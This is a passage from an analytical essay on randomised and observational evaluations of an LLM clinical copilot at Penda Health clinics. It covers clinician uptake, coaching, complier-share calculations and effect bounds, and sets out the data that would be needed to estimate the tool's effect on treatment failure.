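A review of an older version, in which officers had to click a button to request help, shows the same difficulty with harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared the notes before and after the advice in 1,469 visits. Officers followed 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice, which seems alarming.

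When the researchers re-examined the most serious safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who then keeps that treatment appears to follow harmful advice, although she would probably have given the treatment anyway. The researchers caution that they cannot firmly attribute any change in the notes to the tool.

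Officers also used that version selectively. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits within eight months. Officers tended to request advice when a case was difficult or they lacked confidence. The version in the randomised trial checked every visit automatically, so officers did not choose which visits it checked, but they could still follow its advice selectively.

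### How coaching changed uptake

The rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered almost 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda's main measure of uptake was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's final check in at least one category still found a critical problem. Because the tool ran unseen in the comparison group, Korom and colleagues could calculate this share for both groups:

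| Period | Advice shown | Advice hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the rollout | 35–40% | 35–40% | About 0 |
| After active deployment | 20% | 40% | About 20 points |

At first, showing the advice made almost no difference. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that officers often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were. From March, Penda appointed experienced colleagues to coach them, told each officer how her rate compared with her peers' and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. Penda had also fixed a fault that made the advice arrive too late, so the later improvement may not be due to coaching alone.

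If we count visits "not left in red" as agreement and assume that showing the advice never causes a visit to end in red, an estimated 60% of visits after active deployment are always-takers, 20% are never-takers and 20% are compliers, the visits in which the tool could affect care. The same calculation gives almost no compliers at the start of the rollout, although the tool did much the same thing in both periods.

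Physicians who reviewed the notes found 4.3% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, with the tool than without it in the first month, and 12.7% fewer afterwards, when uptake was higher. The intervals for the two estimates overlap, so this is only moderate evidence that uptake drove the improvement. The reviewers also saw only the notes, which were longer when officers had the tool, and fuller notes can make the same drug treatment look better justified.

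The 20% figure has a similar weakness, because an officer can clear an alert without changing the patient's care. For example, the tool gives a red alert when vital signs are missing, and she can clear it by typing in a temperature she has already taken. A stricter definition of agreement, such as whether she changed the treatment, might give a much smaller complier share.

This measure does not capture some effects of the tool. Among officers with access, the share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35% over the rollout, probably because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. One officer said the better notes had influenced colleagues who did not have the tool.

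This learning could also have affected the randomised trial, which involved a similar number of officers at the same clinics and began enrolling patients four days after the rollout ended. If the researchers randomised the officers afresh, about half of those in the control arm had probably just used the tool for up to 11 weeks. Any good or bad habits they kept would make the two arms more alike.

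### If a fifth of patients were compliers

The trial provides no complier share, so the table uses a range of assumed values. Dividing the first set of worst-case bounds, −0.63 to +1.51 points, by each assumed share gives the range for the effect among compliers. The last column divides the published adjusted estimate of −0.5 points by the same share.

| Assumed complier share | Worst-case bounds among compliers | Adjusted estimate among compliers |
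|---|---|---|
| 5% | −12.6 to +30.1 points | −10 points |
| 10% | −6.3 to +15.1 points | −5 points |
| 20% | −3.1 to +7.5 points | −2.5 points |
| 40% | −1.6 to +3.8 points | −1.25 points |

With a share of 20%, following the advice could prevent about 3 treatment failures per 100 compliers or cause between 7 and 8. These bounds do not account for sampling error or the uneven clinics. The adjusted estimate accounts for both, and its interval at the same share runs from about −6.5 to +0.5 points.

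There is little reason to prefer 20% to the other rows. It matches the rollout after active deployment, but Penda introduced no new incentives to use the tool during the trial, so uptake may have fallen, although many officers had already received coaching.

The division also assumes that the advice affects patients only through the recorded agreement. The trial's other results make that doubtful if agreement means responding to a red alert. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, although about the same share of patients with a fever received antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. If a yellow alert or an officer's earlier experience with the tool prompted that choice, the tool changed the patient's care in a visit that had no red alert.

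If 20% of patients were compliers, the trial's original target would also look ambitious. Agweyu and colleagues planned the sample to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If compliers failed treatment as often as everyone else, preventing all their failures would lower the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points. To halve the overall rate, the advice would have to prevent treatment failure in 5% of compliers, so at least that share would have to fail without the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

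### Which counts would allow a real estimate?

The trial team would need to add four sets of figures:

- the share of visits in each arm in which the officer's final decision agreed with the tool, with the tool running unseen in the control arm
- treatment failures and missing outcomes in each arm, separately for visits that agreed with the tool and visits that did not
- the same counts for each clinic, so that the comparison can be made within clinics
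- the outcomes of the 254 patients who saw several officers from one arm

Researchers may still be able to recover part of this. The instructions given to the model are public, and the trial team has promised to release de-identified notes, the tool's outputs and patients' outcomes within a year of publication. If the same version of GPT-4o is still available, researchers could run it on the control officers' finished notes and count how many would end in red. They would also have to run it on the other arm's finished notes, because the live tool checked earlier drafts too.

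Future trials could record clinicians' decisions both before and after they see the tool's advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for every patient, then received a language model's feedback and could revise the plan. Comparing the two plans shows which decisions changed after the feedback, although a few workers might have changed their minds without it. But each patient receives only one course of treatment, so estimating the feedback's effect on harm would still require a randomised group of patients whose health workers never saw it.
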